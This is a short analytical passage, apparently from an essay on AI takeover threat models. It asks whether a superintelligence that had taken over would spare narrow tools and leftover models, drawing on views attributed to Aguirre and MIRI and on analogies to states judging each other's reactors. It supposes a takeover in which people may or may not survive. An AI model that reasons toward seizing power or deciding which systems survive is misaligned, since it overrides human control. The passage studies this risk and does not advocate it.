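Being useful to people would protect a system less from a superintelligence. Aguirre and MIRI would leave narrow tools alone partly because people want better medicines and safer cars, and MIRI would spare existing processors for similar reasons. A superintelligence may not want medicines, could presumably design its own if it did, and would lose almost nothing by deleting a protein-structure program, so people's reluctance to give up such tools is poor evidence that it would keep them.

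The human cases also involve owners with goals. Iraq wanted a weapon, and the start-ups wanted to sell their drugs. If people survived the takeover, a superintelligence could judge a leftover model largely by what its owner was trying to do, as states have judged each other's reactors. If nobody survived, a model file on an abandoned laptop would have no owner to judge it by, and only systems that could act for themselves would have intentions worth examining.
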